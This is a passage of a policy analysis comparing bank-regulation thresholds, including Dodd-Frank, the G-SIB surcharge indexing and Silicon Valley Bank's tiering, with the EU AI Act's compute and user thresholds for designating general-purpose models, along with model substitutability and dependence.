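Sharing an algorithm is not always harmful. If the algorithm in the example recognised the outstanding applicant 80 percent of the time, sharing it would work better than using separate recruiters. Whether greater accuracy outweighs the loss of independent judgement depends on the task.

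Kim and colleagues add that switching to another company's model restores independent judgement only if the two models make different mistakes. An industry could look diverse by market share even if its models all reject the same job applicants.

Designation under DORA would not solve this problem, because a resilient supplier can still give all its customers the same mistaken ranking. Supervisors would have to test how decisions overlap, and perhaps require human judgement or a genuinely different model for some important decisions. Requiring different models just for variety could do more harm than good if the alternatives were much less accurate.

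### Replacing a model

Outages are the clearest sign of dependence. On 10 June 2025, a long disruption at OpenAI affected ChatGPT and the interface other companies use to access its models. Someone drafting an email could reasonably have waited or used a rival chatbot, but a company that had built one model into an automated process would have needed a backup that already worked.

Switching models may take only a small change to the software, but making sure that the new model behaves acceptably takes longer. Instructions that worked with the old model may produce different answers, tools may stop working together, and a bank may need to repeat its tests for accuracy, discrimination and security. Switching is harder for agents that take actions than for a chatbot whose answers an employee checks.

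An alternative developer may also lack the capacity to take on a larger one's customers. A developer with 5 percent of the market would need eight times its current capacity to serve all the customers of one with 40 percent, on top of what its existing users need. DORA's criterion of whether an alternative has "the required capacity" is therefore more useful than a count of the models on sale.

Models with downloadable weights reduce dependence on any one developer, because customers can run them on their own computers or through several cloud companies. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the best such model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American alternative, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind. For most banking tasks, a model from six months ago would probably be good enough.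 Customers would still need chips to run these models, and some would not be allowed to use a Chinese one.

Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that a well-publicised failure of one model could also reduce trust in the alternatives, because people tend to abandon an algorithm quickly after seeing it make a mistake. That would make models less substitutable just when customers needed to switch.

The US government's dispute with Anthropic tested how easily users can replace one AI model with another. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, including Claude, but gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase them out. The State Department moved its staff chatbot to an OpenAI model within days. Switching was harder for defence contractors that had built Claude into software for classified networks, because a replacement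 needed access to those networks as well as similar abilities.

The dispute continued in court, where judges upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in September. A regulator assessing dependence can learn more from whether replacing Claude takes days or months than from its overall market share, because the same model can be easy to replace in a chatbot and difficult to replace in a military system.

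The agencies also had advantages they would lack in a sudden failure. Anthropic's service was still running, other developers were still in business, and the agencies were not looking for a replacement at the same time as many other customers. Their experience shows that customers can replace a leading model, but it is weaker evidence that they could do so during a crisis.

### Does dependence make a model dangerous?

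A sceptic of designating AI developers in this way could argue that models are much easier to replace than payment systems. A payment system is useful because other people use it, so a bank cannot simply move to a new one by itself. But a bank can change its AI model without its customers or competitors having to switch too. It can also run two models side by side until it trusts the new one.

This argument against giving AI developers bank-like duties is persuasive for most current uses, but less so for agents that companies have spent months connecting to their own data and tools. Even for those agents, the sensible response may be to designate a particular service, as the UK does, and require its provider to help customers leave safely.

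A more basic objection is that dependence is not what makes a capable model dangerous. A designation rule based only on dependence would put a model that sorts invoices for half of Europe ahead of a little-used model that could help an attacker, even though the invoice model might never threaten anyone's life.

Protecting customers against a developer's failure can conflict with preventing misuse of its models. Publishing a model's weights makes it easier for customers to keep using the model if its developer fails, but nobody can then recall it if it turns out to help people do dangerous things.

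Given this objection, dependence cannot replace tests of capability, but regulators worried about capability still need to know who depends on a model. A power to recall or shut down a dangerous model is less credible if hospitals and banks cannot work without that model. Officials could have to choose, as they did with AIG in 2008, between letting a dangerous situation continue and causing wider damage by stopping it.

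Planning how to replace a model would make it easier to order a shutdown. Regulators could require the developer of a widely used model to give customers their data and instructions in a portable form, warn them before withdrawing a version, and take part in tests of backup systems. These duties would cost less than holding bank-style capital and would address dependence on the model more directly.

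### What user counts leave out

The threshold of 10,000 registered business users in Annex XIII of the AI Act is a poor measure of dependence because it treats all business users alike. A model that 10,000 small shops use to write advertisements would meet it, but a model that ten clearing houses use to manage risk would not. DORA's criteria measure dependence better because they include customers' systemic importance and count only services that support important functions.

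The figure can also miss indirect users. A software company that builds a model into a product for 500 banks might appear in the developer's records as one business user. Counting the banks would require information from the software company. If another 300 banks used the same model through a cloud provider, someone would have to combine the two sets of records and remove duplicates. A model with downloadable weights might have many important users, hardly any of whom are registered.

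To judge whether customers could leave, a regulator would need more than a user count. It would need to know what each important customer uses the model for, which version it uses, where that version runs, and what would happen if it stopped. It would also need evidence that the customer's backup works, preferably from a recent test in which the customer switched to it. An estimate of how many customers the backup supplier could accept would help prevent several banks from relying on the same spare capacity.

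Financial firms could report much of this through the registers that DORA already requires. A few extra fields could identify the underlying model, its developer and the cloud it runs on. Suppliers would have to provide the details, since the UK survey found that 81 percent of respondents relied on vendor assurance and contracts to understand outside AI systems.

Registers would still not show whether two models make the same mistakes. To find out, the AI Office or a financial supervisor would have to give several models the same confidential set of realistic tasks and compare their errors. Studying how agents influence one another would require records of their interactions, or experiments like Vaid's with the tools that companies really use.

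Collecting all this for every small business would be excessive. The EU could start with only the critical or important functions of financial firms already covered by DORA. If many of the registers listed the same model, supervisors could ask about backups and test whether the main alternatives fail on the same tasks. This evidence would give them a much better reason to designate the model's developer than the number of registered accounts would.

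## The 50 billion dollar bank threshold and how fixed limits age

The Dodd-Frank Act used a fixed number, as the AI Act does with its figures of 10,000 business users and 10^25 FLOP. Section 165 directed the Federal Reserve to impose stricter standards, including higher capital requirements, on every bank holding company (a company that owns one or more banks) with at least $50 billion of assets. A bank holding company came under Section 165 automatically when it reached that threshold, whereas FSOC must vote to designate other financial companies.

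### From $50 billion to $250 billion

Critics thought the $50 billion threshold was far too low. A regional lender with $60 billion of ordinary loans had little in common with JPMorgan, which had more than $2 trillion of assets, yet Section 165 covered both. The Federal Reserve could make the standards stricter for riskier banks, but it had little room to exempt the smaller ones. In 2014 Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor who led its work on supervision, suggested raising the threshold to about $100 billion. Barney Frank, the congressman for whom the Dodd-Frank Act is partly named, also came to regard $50 billion as a mistake.

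In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve keep applying the stricter standards to banks with at least $100 billion in certain circumstances, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026). Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, was between those two amounts.

The passage of time explains surprisingly little of the increase. Between 2010 and 2018, US consumer prices rose by about 15 percent and nominal GDP, the value of the economy's output at current prices, by about 37 percent. An adjustment for either would have given a much lower figure than Congress chose:

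adjusted for prices: $50 billion × 1.15 = $57.5 billion

adjusted for GDP: $50 billion × 1.37 = $68.5 billion

The rest of the increase reflected a change of mind about which banks needed stricter rules. That change may have been justified, but it is a different decision from keeping the threshold up to date, and the two are easy to confuse when a legislature makes both at once.

### Choosing an index

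US regulators now want many thresholds to adjust automatically. In July 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, proposed raising some of its thresholds to reflect past inflation and then adjusting them every two years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC proposes tying agency regulatory thresholds to inflation* (2025). In June 2026 it proposed raising the asset threshold above which banks must plan for their own orderly failure from $50 billion to $100 billion, again with later adjustments for inflation, according to the ABA Banking Journal.

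A third FDIC proposal, on the fees that banks pay for deposit insurance, would raise the upper limit for a "small" bank from $10 billion to $30 billion and then index it every four years. Seay (2026) reports that 76 banks would move into the small group. US prices take roughly forty years to triple, so most of this increase is also a policy decision rather than an adjustment for inflation.

A bill in Congress, H.R. 6553, would adjust Dodd-Frank's thresholds for GDP growth every five years from 2031. According to a summary by Congress Docket, it would round amounts of $100 billion or more up to the nearest $50 billion. If GDP had grown by 25 percent, the $250 billion threshold would rise to $312.5 billion and be rounded up to $350 billion, while the $100 billion threshold would become $150 billion. If the summary describes the rule correctly, the $100 billion threshold would rise to $150 billion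 even if GDP had grown by only 1 percent.

Whether a threshold is indexed to prices or to GDP also makes a large difference over time. Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, argued for GDP in a statement published by the Federal Reserve (2026), because a bank's systemic importance depends on its size relative to the economy. His example was Bank of America, the largest bank in the world in 1930 with $6 billion. Adjusted for consumer prices, that is about $120 billion today, below the current $250 billion threshold. But $6 billion was about 6.5 percent of US GDP in 1930, and the same share of today's economy is about $2 trillion.

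Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice-chair for supervision, floated a similar idea in January 2026. *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*, a *Risk Quantum* analysis, found that her idea would raise the Federal Reserve's asset thresholds by 41.8 percent, so the $100 billion threshold would become about $142 billion. Two banks, Synchrony and Flagstar, would then fall below the lowest threshold for large banks.

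Waller's argument seems right for banks. A larger economy can absorb a larger loss, so a bank that grows more slowly than the economy becomes less of a threat to it. But the argument applies only to financial losses that the rest of the economy has to bear, and some harms from AI are not losses of that kind.

### Two scores for the same banks

The Federal Reserve scores the largest US banks in two ways. The first method is essentially the Basel score, which measures each bank's share of totals that change every year. The second multiplies a bank's own dollar amounts by fixed coefficients that the Federal Reserve derived from worldwide totals for 2012 and 2013. This method also replaces substitutability with reliance on short-term wholesale funding, which is money that investors and other firms lend for short periods and can quickly withdraw. Each method produces a capital surcharge, and the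 bank must meet the larger one.

Suppose that a bank scores 200 under both methods, and that over several years the bank, its competitors and the economy all grow by half. Leaving short-term funding aside, the results are:

first method: 200, because the bank's share has not changed

second method: 200 × 1.5 = 300

The surcharge under the second method rises from 1 to 1.5 percent, even though the bank has not become more important relative to the others.

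The Federal Reserve chose fixed coefficients in 2015 so that a bank's score would depend only on its own activities and the bank could plan its capital. The Basel Committee had wanted a stable target for the same reason but gave up on fixing its totals. The Federal Reserve knew that growth and inflation would push scores up, and promised to review the coefficients from time to time. From the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, the eight US G-SIBs' combined scores rose by 18 percent under the second method but fell by 3 percent under the first.

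In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed to divide most of the coefficients by 1.2, which would roughly undo this divergence. It would then lower them every year as a three-year average of nominal GDP grows. It would not raise them if that average fell, because doing so would require banks to hold more capital in the middle of a long recession. It also asked for comments on using consumer prices instead, as its other capital proposals do. The comment period ended on 18 June.

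Both sides object to the size of the adjustment. The Financial Services Forum's *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, which puts the case for the largest US banks, argues that the Federal Reserve should correct for all growth since the end of 2012, when nominal economic activity was little more than half its present level. That would mean dividing by 1.91. For the bank in the example:

300 ÷ 1.2 = 250, a surcharge of 1.5 percent

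300 ÷ 1.91 = 157, a surcharge of 1 percent

On the other side, *Surcharge of the light-touch brigade* calculates that the proposal would cut the capital the surcharge requires by 10 percent, compared with 2.4 percent if the Federal Reserve only updated the data behind the coefficients. It also estimates that indexing the coefficients to GDP since 2015 would have cut them by 39.4 percent by 2025. The choice of starting date therefore has a large effect, since the gap between 1.2 and 1.91 equals more than nine years of growth at 5 percent.

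GDP indexing has an advantage over the Basel method because it compares banks with the economy that would suffer if they failed, and not just with one another. If all large banks doubled in size while the economy did not grow, their scores would double under an indexed second method but stay the same under the Basel method.

### How many models exceed 10^25 FLOP

EU legislators agreed on the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when only four known models exceeded it. The largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, had used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. By April 2025, about 30 models exceeded the threshold, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025).

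No reliable public count of models above the threshold exists for December 2026. The most detailed list, from the research institute Epoch AI, includes 33 models, but the newest date from mid-2025. Epoch AI thought another 22 were probably below the threshold but could not rule them out. The 33 include GPT-4, which led the field in 2023, and a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco at about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

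Even this list is partly guesswork, because Epoch AI had to estimate some of the figures from benchmark scores. When tested on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It gave an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. An outsider relying on the estimate would have wrongly placed that model above the EU's threshold.

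Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models in three steps. They first project total AI compute, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case. They then assume that 40 percent of it goes to training released models, falling to 30 percent from 2027. Finally, they divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest typically used about 90 percent of training compute. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with different assumptions about growth and the largest model's share.

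The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. The first two forecast columns are running totals, and the last counts only new models in that year.

| End of year | Total above 10^25 FLOP | Total above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
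| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The median total of models above the fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP rises from 117 to 165 during 2028, an increase of about 48. The relative threshold adds about 15 models each year, so the fixed threshold adds about three times as many in 2028, and its yearly additions keep growing. Comparing 165 with 15 would exaggerate the difference, because 165 is a cumulative total and 15 is a yearly count.

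The EU may regulate fewer models than these totals, because some Chinese models will never be on sale in Europe and some image and video models may not count as general-purpose. It may also regulate more, because Kumar and Manning rely on a database of notable models, which misses some less prominent ones, and they leave out modified versions that might count as new models.

So far the forecast for 10^25 FLOP looks reasonable. The median forecast rises from 23 models at the end of 2024 to 45 at the end of 2025, which implies about 34 in mid-2025, close to Epoch AI's count of 33. This is a weak test, because it covers only a few months and undisclosed models could change the count. Kumar and Manning also report that their method reproduces the figures for 2020 to 2023, but they built it using data from those years.

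The forecasts for 10^26 FLOP are more doubtful. Kumar and Manning expect 24 models above that level by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 10 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which shows that a leading laboratory can release a series of frontier models while adding few to the total. Either forecast could still be right, since other developers may have trained more large models.

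### The Commission's power to change the threshold

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds as technology develops. These are measures the Commission adopts under powers granted by an existing law. Parliament and the member states can block them but do not have to pass new legislation. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the Commission could change the threshold or add others so that the rule continues to single out the most advanced models.

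Although the article uses the word "shall", it requires an amendment only when one is necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. Its two examples of relevant developments also support opposite changes. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more models exceed the threshold, which is an argument for raising it. Better algorithms are an argument for lowering it, because they let developers achieve the same capabilities with less compute.

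An official quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons said that many models had probably passed the compute threshold, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities were possible with less compute. No single number can solve both problems, since raising the threshold would miss more of the capable models that use less compute, and lowering it would cover even more models.

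The Commission does not appear to have used its power. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that it planned to brief member states in September 2025 on updating the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April 2026. Article 51, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, still gave the threshold as 10^25 in September 2026, after the Commission's enforcement powers had begun.

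This delay came even though the Commission can change the EU's threshold on its own. Changing Dodd-Frank's threshold took eight years and an act of Congress, and California's yearly review of its definitions can lead only to recommendations to legislators. But the Commission still has to decide what the threshold is for. France and Germany's argument about burdens on local companies would apply even if the state of the art had not moved since 2023, just as most of Congress's increase had little to do with inflation.

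### A fixed and a relative limit compared

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It advises against using compute to track a particular level of capability, which becomes harder as algorithms improve. A relative limit suits the first purpose well. In Kumar and Manning's version, a regulator finds the largest existing model every three months and covers any new model that uses at least a tenth of its compute.

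A numerical example shows how such a limit and the EU's fixed one would treat equally capable models. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose the largest run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and that this amount keeps growing at the same rate. Suppose also that a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 can give an attacker serious help, and that better algorithms halve the compute needed each year for the same ability.

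| Year | A tenth of the largest run | Compute needed for the dangerous ability | Above the relative limit? | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| 2027 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2028 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2029 | 6.25 × 10^27 | 7.5 × 10^24 | No | No |

In this example, the relative limit misses a new model with this ability after one year, and the fixed limit misses it after three. The relative limit would miss it even if the frontier stopped growing. If the largest run stayed at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the limit would be a tenth of that, or 5 × 10^25, and a new model with this ability would need only 3 × 10^25 in 2027.

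If a company trains a customer-service model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2028, the fixed limit covers it, although the model uses only about a sixtieth of the compute at which the relative limit begins. The company would probably complain that an outdated limit covers an ordinary model. The model may be ordinary for 2028 and still as capable as a leading model from 2026, because in this example a competent developer could by then produce the dangerous ability with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Whether covering the model is a mistake depends on what it can do and on whether that ability is still dangerous.

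An ability sometimes becomes less dangerous as the frontier advances. If better models help companies find and repair flaws in their software, an older model becomes less useful for attacking them. This is a reason to let a limit rise for some cyber risks. It is a much weaker reason for biological weapons, because training a larger model does not make people resistant to a disease. Waller's reasoning about banks therefore applies to only some AI risks.

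The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports a relative limit more strongly than this argument about danger does, because under that definition an older model can lose its classification when better ones appear. The Commission could not prevent this by changing the compute threshold, because Article 51(3) does not let it rewrite the definition.

### One company's training run

A single company can also change a relative limit. Before February 2025, the largest training run with a compute figure on Epoch AI's list was Gemini Ultra's, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a limit of one-tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24. That month xAI released Grok-3, which had used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the limit would have risen to 4.6 × 10^25. A week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models of the time. Its training used an estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP,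 well above the old limit, but it would have fallen below the new one because a competitor had trained a larger model.

The Basel score is less vulnerable to this because its totals combine data from more than 75 banks. An AI regulator could get some of the same protection by using the tenth-largest recent training run, or an average of the largest few, instead of the single largest.

The jump would also have made it hard for Anthropic to plan. A developer deciding how much compute to use cannot know what its competitors will release before it finishes, particularly if they keep their figures secret. Under the EU's current rule, a developer only has to compare its own plans with 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's three-month periods would give developers some certainty, but a training project can last longer than that.

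The Federal Reserve's proposal suggests a better compromise. The Fed would publish new coefficients once a year, using a method announced in advance. The Commission could similarly publish an annual compute limit and apply the limit in force when a developer starts pre-training. The developer would then know its status from the beginning, and a competitor's release during training could not change it. The Commission would still need confidential compute figures from the largest developers to set the limit accurately.

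An annual limit of this kind would work best alongside a fixed one. The annual limit would identify the 10 to 20 models that should automatically carry the full duties. A fixed limit of 10^25 FLOP or lower would be the first filter and would trigger only notification and capability tests. The Commission would need to review the fixed limit too, but mainly to lower it as algorithms improve. US bank indexing would be a poor guide for that review, because H.R. 6553 and the Federal Reserve's proposal both allow only adjustments that lighten requirements.

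A provider's duties for a model already covered should not end merely because the annual limit rises. To end them, the provider should have to show that the model's abilities no longer pose the risk, for example because defences have improved. Providers of some older models would then have duties that did not automatically apply to new models of the same size, but the Commission could use the tests at the fixed limit to find the new models that warranted the same duties.

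The Commission said in 2024 that it could introduce additional thresholds, so it may be able to create an annual limit under Article 51(3). But reducing the duties for models between the two limits might require legislation, because Article 55 applies the same duties to every model with systemic risk.

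## Silicon Valley Bank and graduated obligations

Unlike the AI Act, US rules for large banks increase duties in steps. In 2019, after Congress raised the threshold for stricter standards, the Federal Reserve sorted banks with at least $100 billion of assets into four categories. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, entered the least strict category in 2021 and failed in March 2023.

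### The four categories

The table summarises the main criteria and some of the duties in the Federal Reserve's *Prudential standards for large bank holding companies, savings and loan holding companies* (2019). A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in an imagined crisis, and liquidity data show how easily it could meet withdrawals.

| Category | Which US banks | Stress tests | Liquidity data |
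|---|---|---|---|
| I | US G-SIBs | Every year, by the Fed and by the bank | Daily |
| II | $700 billion of assets, or $75 billion of cross-border activity | Every year, by the Fed and by the bank | Daily |
| III | $250 billion of assets, or $75 billion of short-term wholesale funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure | Every year by the Fed; the bank publishes its own results every other year | Daily or monthly |
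| IV | $100 billion of assets | Every other year, by the Fed only | Monthly |

G-SIBs also face the capital surcharge and a stricter limit on borrowing. Other banks with at least $100 billion of assets move to a higher category if they pass any one of the limits. A bank with $150 billion of assets and $80 billion of cross-border activity is in Category II, along with banks more than four times its size. The Fed had considered a single score like the Basel one, but most commenters found separate indicators simpler and more transparent.

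Within a category, some duties apply only when a bank meets a further condition. The liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. According to the Federal Reserve's review of SVB's failure, a Category IV bank is exempt until its short-term wholesale funding reaches $50 billion, and then has to cover only 70 percent of those withdrawals.

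None of the five indicators (size and the four in the table with $75 billion thresholds) measured how fast a bank was growing, how much it would lose if interest rates rose, or how many of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit. SVB was unusual in all three respects.

### SVB's growth and failure

SVB's assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $116 billion a year later and $212 billion at the end of 2021, according to its *2022 proxy statement*. Start-ups were raising record sums from investors and depositing the money at SVB, which put much of it into long-term bonds. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, 94 percent of SVB's deposits were uninsured, compared with an average of 41 percent at comparable large banks. But its main capital ratio was 12 percent, two percentage points above the average for those banks.

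The rules were slow to catch up with this growth. A bank's category depends on its average assets over four quarters, which lag behind its current size if it is growing fast. SVB grew by about 16 percent a quarter in 2021. If a bank growing at that rate has $80 billion of assets in the first quarter, its average passes $100 billion only in the fourth, when it already has about $125 billion:

(80 + 93 + 108 + 125) ÷ 4 ≈ 101

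SVB's average assets passed $100 billion in June 2021, and the Fed first listed it in Category IV that November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*. Most of the new requirements took effect later. SVB's liquidity requirements began in July 2022. The stress-test rules gave it until January 2023, but the Fed tested Category IV banks only in even-numbered years, so SVB's first test would have been in 2024.

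By then the bank no longer existed. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds, and its customers were using up their cash. On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and SVB expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, when California's banking regulator closed it. Together, these amounts were about 85 percent of its deposits. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, had lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days.

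On 12 March the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC invoked an emergency exception for systemic risk. This let the FDIC protect all deposits, whatever their size, at SVB and at Signature Bank, a New York lender that had also just failed. Most of the stricter standards had not applied to Signature because it had no holding company. In May the FDIC estimated that SVB's failure would cost its insurance fund about $16.1 billion, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

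Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice-chair for supervision, wrote that contagion from SVB had "systemic consequences not contemplated by the Federal Reserve's tailoring framework", as quoted in Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. "Tailoring" is the Fed's term for setting its rules in tiers.

### Lighter rules or poor supervision?

The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of Barr's April 2023 review attributes SVB's failure first to its managers, then to its supervisors. It also attributes the failure to the lighter rules and a policy change that made supervisors less assertive.

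The best evidence against the lighter rules comes from the liquidity ratio. In every month from March 2022 to February 2023, SVB would have passed the 70 percent version of the ratio but failed the full version, which the old rules would have applied because of SVB's foreign exposure. Under the old rules, SVB would also have had its first stress test in 2020 and would have had to count losses on some of its bonds, lowering its main capital ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 percent.

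It is less clear that these requirements would have saved the bank. SVB was about $14 billion short of the full liquidity requirement in February 2023, a tenth of the roughly $140 billion that customers withdrew or were expected to withdraw in two days. Stress tests might not have helped much either, because the Fed's 2022 scenario assumed that interest rates would fall. The old rules would probably have helped most by forcing SVB to confront its weaknesses while it still had time to raise capital or change its investments.

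Supervisors had found many of those weaknesses anyway. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Officials spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its problems, but it failed before they delivered it. The inspector general criticised supervisors for not adapting as SVB grew and for not looking closely enough at its interest-rate risk. *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Davis Polk, notes that the inspector general blamed tailoring for weaker supervision only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion of assets.

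Michelle Bowman, who now has Barr's former job, objected in a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2023) that his review was the work of one Board member and that the others had no chance to contribute. The Fed later commissioned another review from an outside firm, Starling, which reported its first findings in September 2026. Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's main vulnerabilities by March 2022. It blamed their delay on a long-standing fear of acting without certainty, not on tailoring, according to the Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026).

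This has not settled the argument. In *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, Campbell (2026) points out that the preliminary findings reassess three earlier government reviews. In June, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) had already published a letter to Bowman citing Barr's evidence that the previous leadership changed how supervisors behaved. In *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, Appel (2026) still blames the Board's own decisions for the conditions that led to the failure.

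Starling's conclusion addresses only part of the dispute. Even if tailoring did not make supervisors hesitate in 2022, it had left SVB with weaker requirements. Tailoring also affected who supervised the bank. In 2018 the Fed raised the threshold for its large-bank supervision programme from $50 billion to $100 billion, which by Barr's account delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. Poor supervision seems the better explanation for the final year, when officials knew about serious problems and had the power to act, but the lighter rules were more to blame in the years before that.

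### What the steps did and did not solve

Under a single $100 billion threshold, a bank that grew from $99 billion to $101 billion in assets would have gone from having none of the duties to having all of them. Categories make each increase in duties smaller, but they create more thresholds, and each one needs definitions and a timetable. SVB hired consultants to help it prepare, and both the bank and its supervisors spent considerable effort working out which rules applied and when.

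Moving between categories can also disrupt supervision. When SVB joined the large-bank programme in 2021, its supervisory team grew from about 8 people to 20, but the new team needed time to learn about the bank. SVB's previous supervisors had given it satisfactory ratings, which made the new team reluctant to downgrade it soon after the move. If the EU ever adds a lighter category for AI models, the AI Office should not treat a clean record in that category as evidence that a model is ready for a stricter one.

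Phase-in periods make sense for a bank that grows by 5 percent a year, because it can see the threshold coming and does not become much larger while it prepares. A bank growing as fast as SVB did in 2021 would have to start preparing at about $55 billion to be ready a year later at $100 billion:

$100 billion ÷ 1.83 ≈ $55 billion

That is close to the $50 billion threshold that Congress had abandoned. Regulators could instead impose duties early on a fast-growing bank, based on its projected size, without restoring the old threshold for slower-growing banks.

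The AI Act largely avoids this problem for new models, because its duties begin as soon as a model meets the threshold. Only models on the market before August 2025 have a long transition period. California's law has a delay more like SVB's, because its heavier duties depend on the previous year's revenue.

### Two steps in law and more in the code

The EU AI Act has two main levels of duties for general-purpose models. Providers must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also meet the duties in Article 55. The Act does not subdivide these models the way the Fed's four categories subdivide large banks, so a model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP has the same legal duties as one trained with fifty times as much compute.

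The code of practice softens this by making the depth of assessment, the safeguards and the amount of documentation proportionate to the risk. For each of the four risks it singles out, a provider must define measurable risk tiers based mainly on capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. The provider must then explain which safeguards each tier requires. A provider can also skip outside evaluators if it shows that its model is at least as safe as one that has already been fully assessed.

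The code therefore scales obligations more flexibly than the Fed's rule, but much less predictably. A bank can look up its category in a public table, while an AI provider draws up its own tiers, and two providers could put the same ability in different ones. The AI Office can challenge their choices, but with a few dozen staff it will struggle to compare them all. It could start by publishing common tiers for one risk, such as help with biological weapons, where inconsistent standards could be especially dangerous.

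### Adding tiers by reach or capability

EU negotiators considered more tiers of obligations before they settled on two. In October 2023 Spain, which was then leading the talks among member states, proposed separate rules for foundation models, "very capable" foundation models, and general-purpose systems used at scale. Under the third category, wide use would have triggered its own set of rules. In the final Act, reach is only one of the criteria the Commission considers when it designates a model.

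Meanwhile, companies were trying out tiers based on measured capability. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, defined safety levels and committed the company to stronger security and stricter controls on use if tests showed that a model had the dangerous abilities associated with a higher level. But a company can rewrite its own policy, and competitors do not have to follow it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose using compute as a filter and capability tests to decide on safeguards, which could give regulators a more stable version of the same idea.

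Such tiers would put the heaviest duties on the most dangerous models, including those trained with little compute. The main drawback is that developers would learn their duties late, because nobody can test a model before it exists. If strong security became mandatory only after a model failed a test, thieves might already have copied it.

The two kinds of trigger could therefore apply to different duties. Planned compute would trigger security and early testing, so that both were in place from the start of training, while test results would determine any restrictions on access. A provider would then know about its most expensive preparations in advance, and would not have to restrict a model that turned out to be harmless.

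A model would also need a separate tier for each risk. If a model can help with cyberattacks but has little ability in biology, its developer needs to monitor for hackers but does not need to filter questions about pathogens. The Fed does something similar when it imposes the liquidity ratio on a Category IV bank because of its short-term funding, without moving the bank into Category III.

This precision makes the rule more complicated. With three tiers for each of the code's four risks, a model could have any of 81 combinations of duties. A provider would need to consult only four short lists, but it would have to run and defend four sets of tests, and a small change in a score could move a model into a different tier. Two tiers per risk would probably be enough at first. Regulators could add a third for any risk where they had a test that reliably separated it from the second tier and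 a safeguard that only the third tier needed.

### Abilities that change after release

SVB tripled in size in two years, but an AI model can become more capable without getting bigger. Its provider might train it further, connect it to new tools or let it spend more time on each question.

Under the code of practice, a provider that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier safety case must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models on the market, the provider must normally send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned to retest for dangerous abilities every three months, partly to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools.

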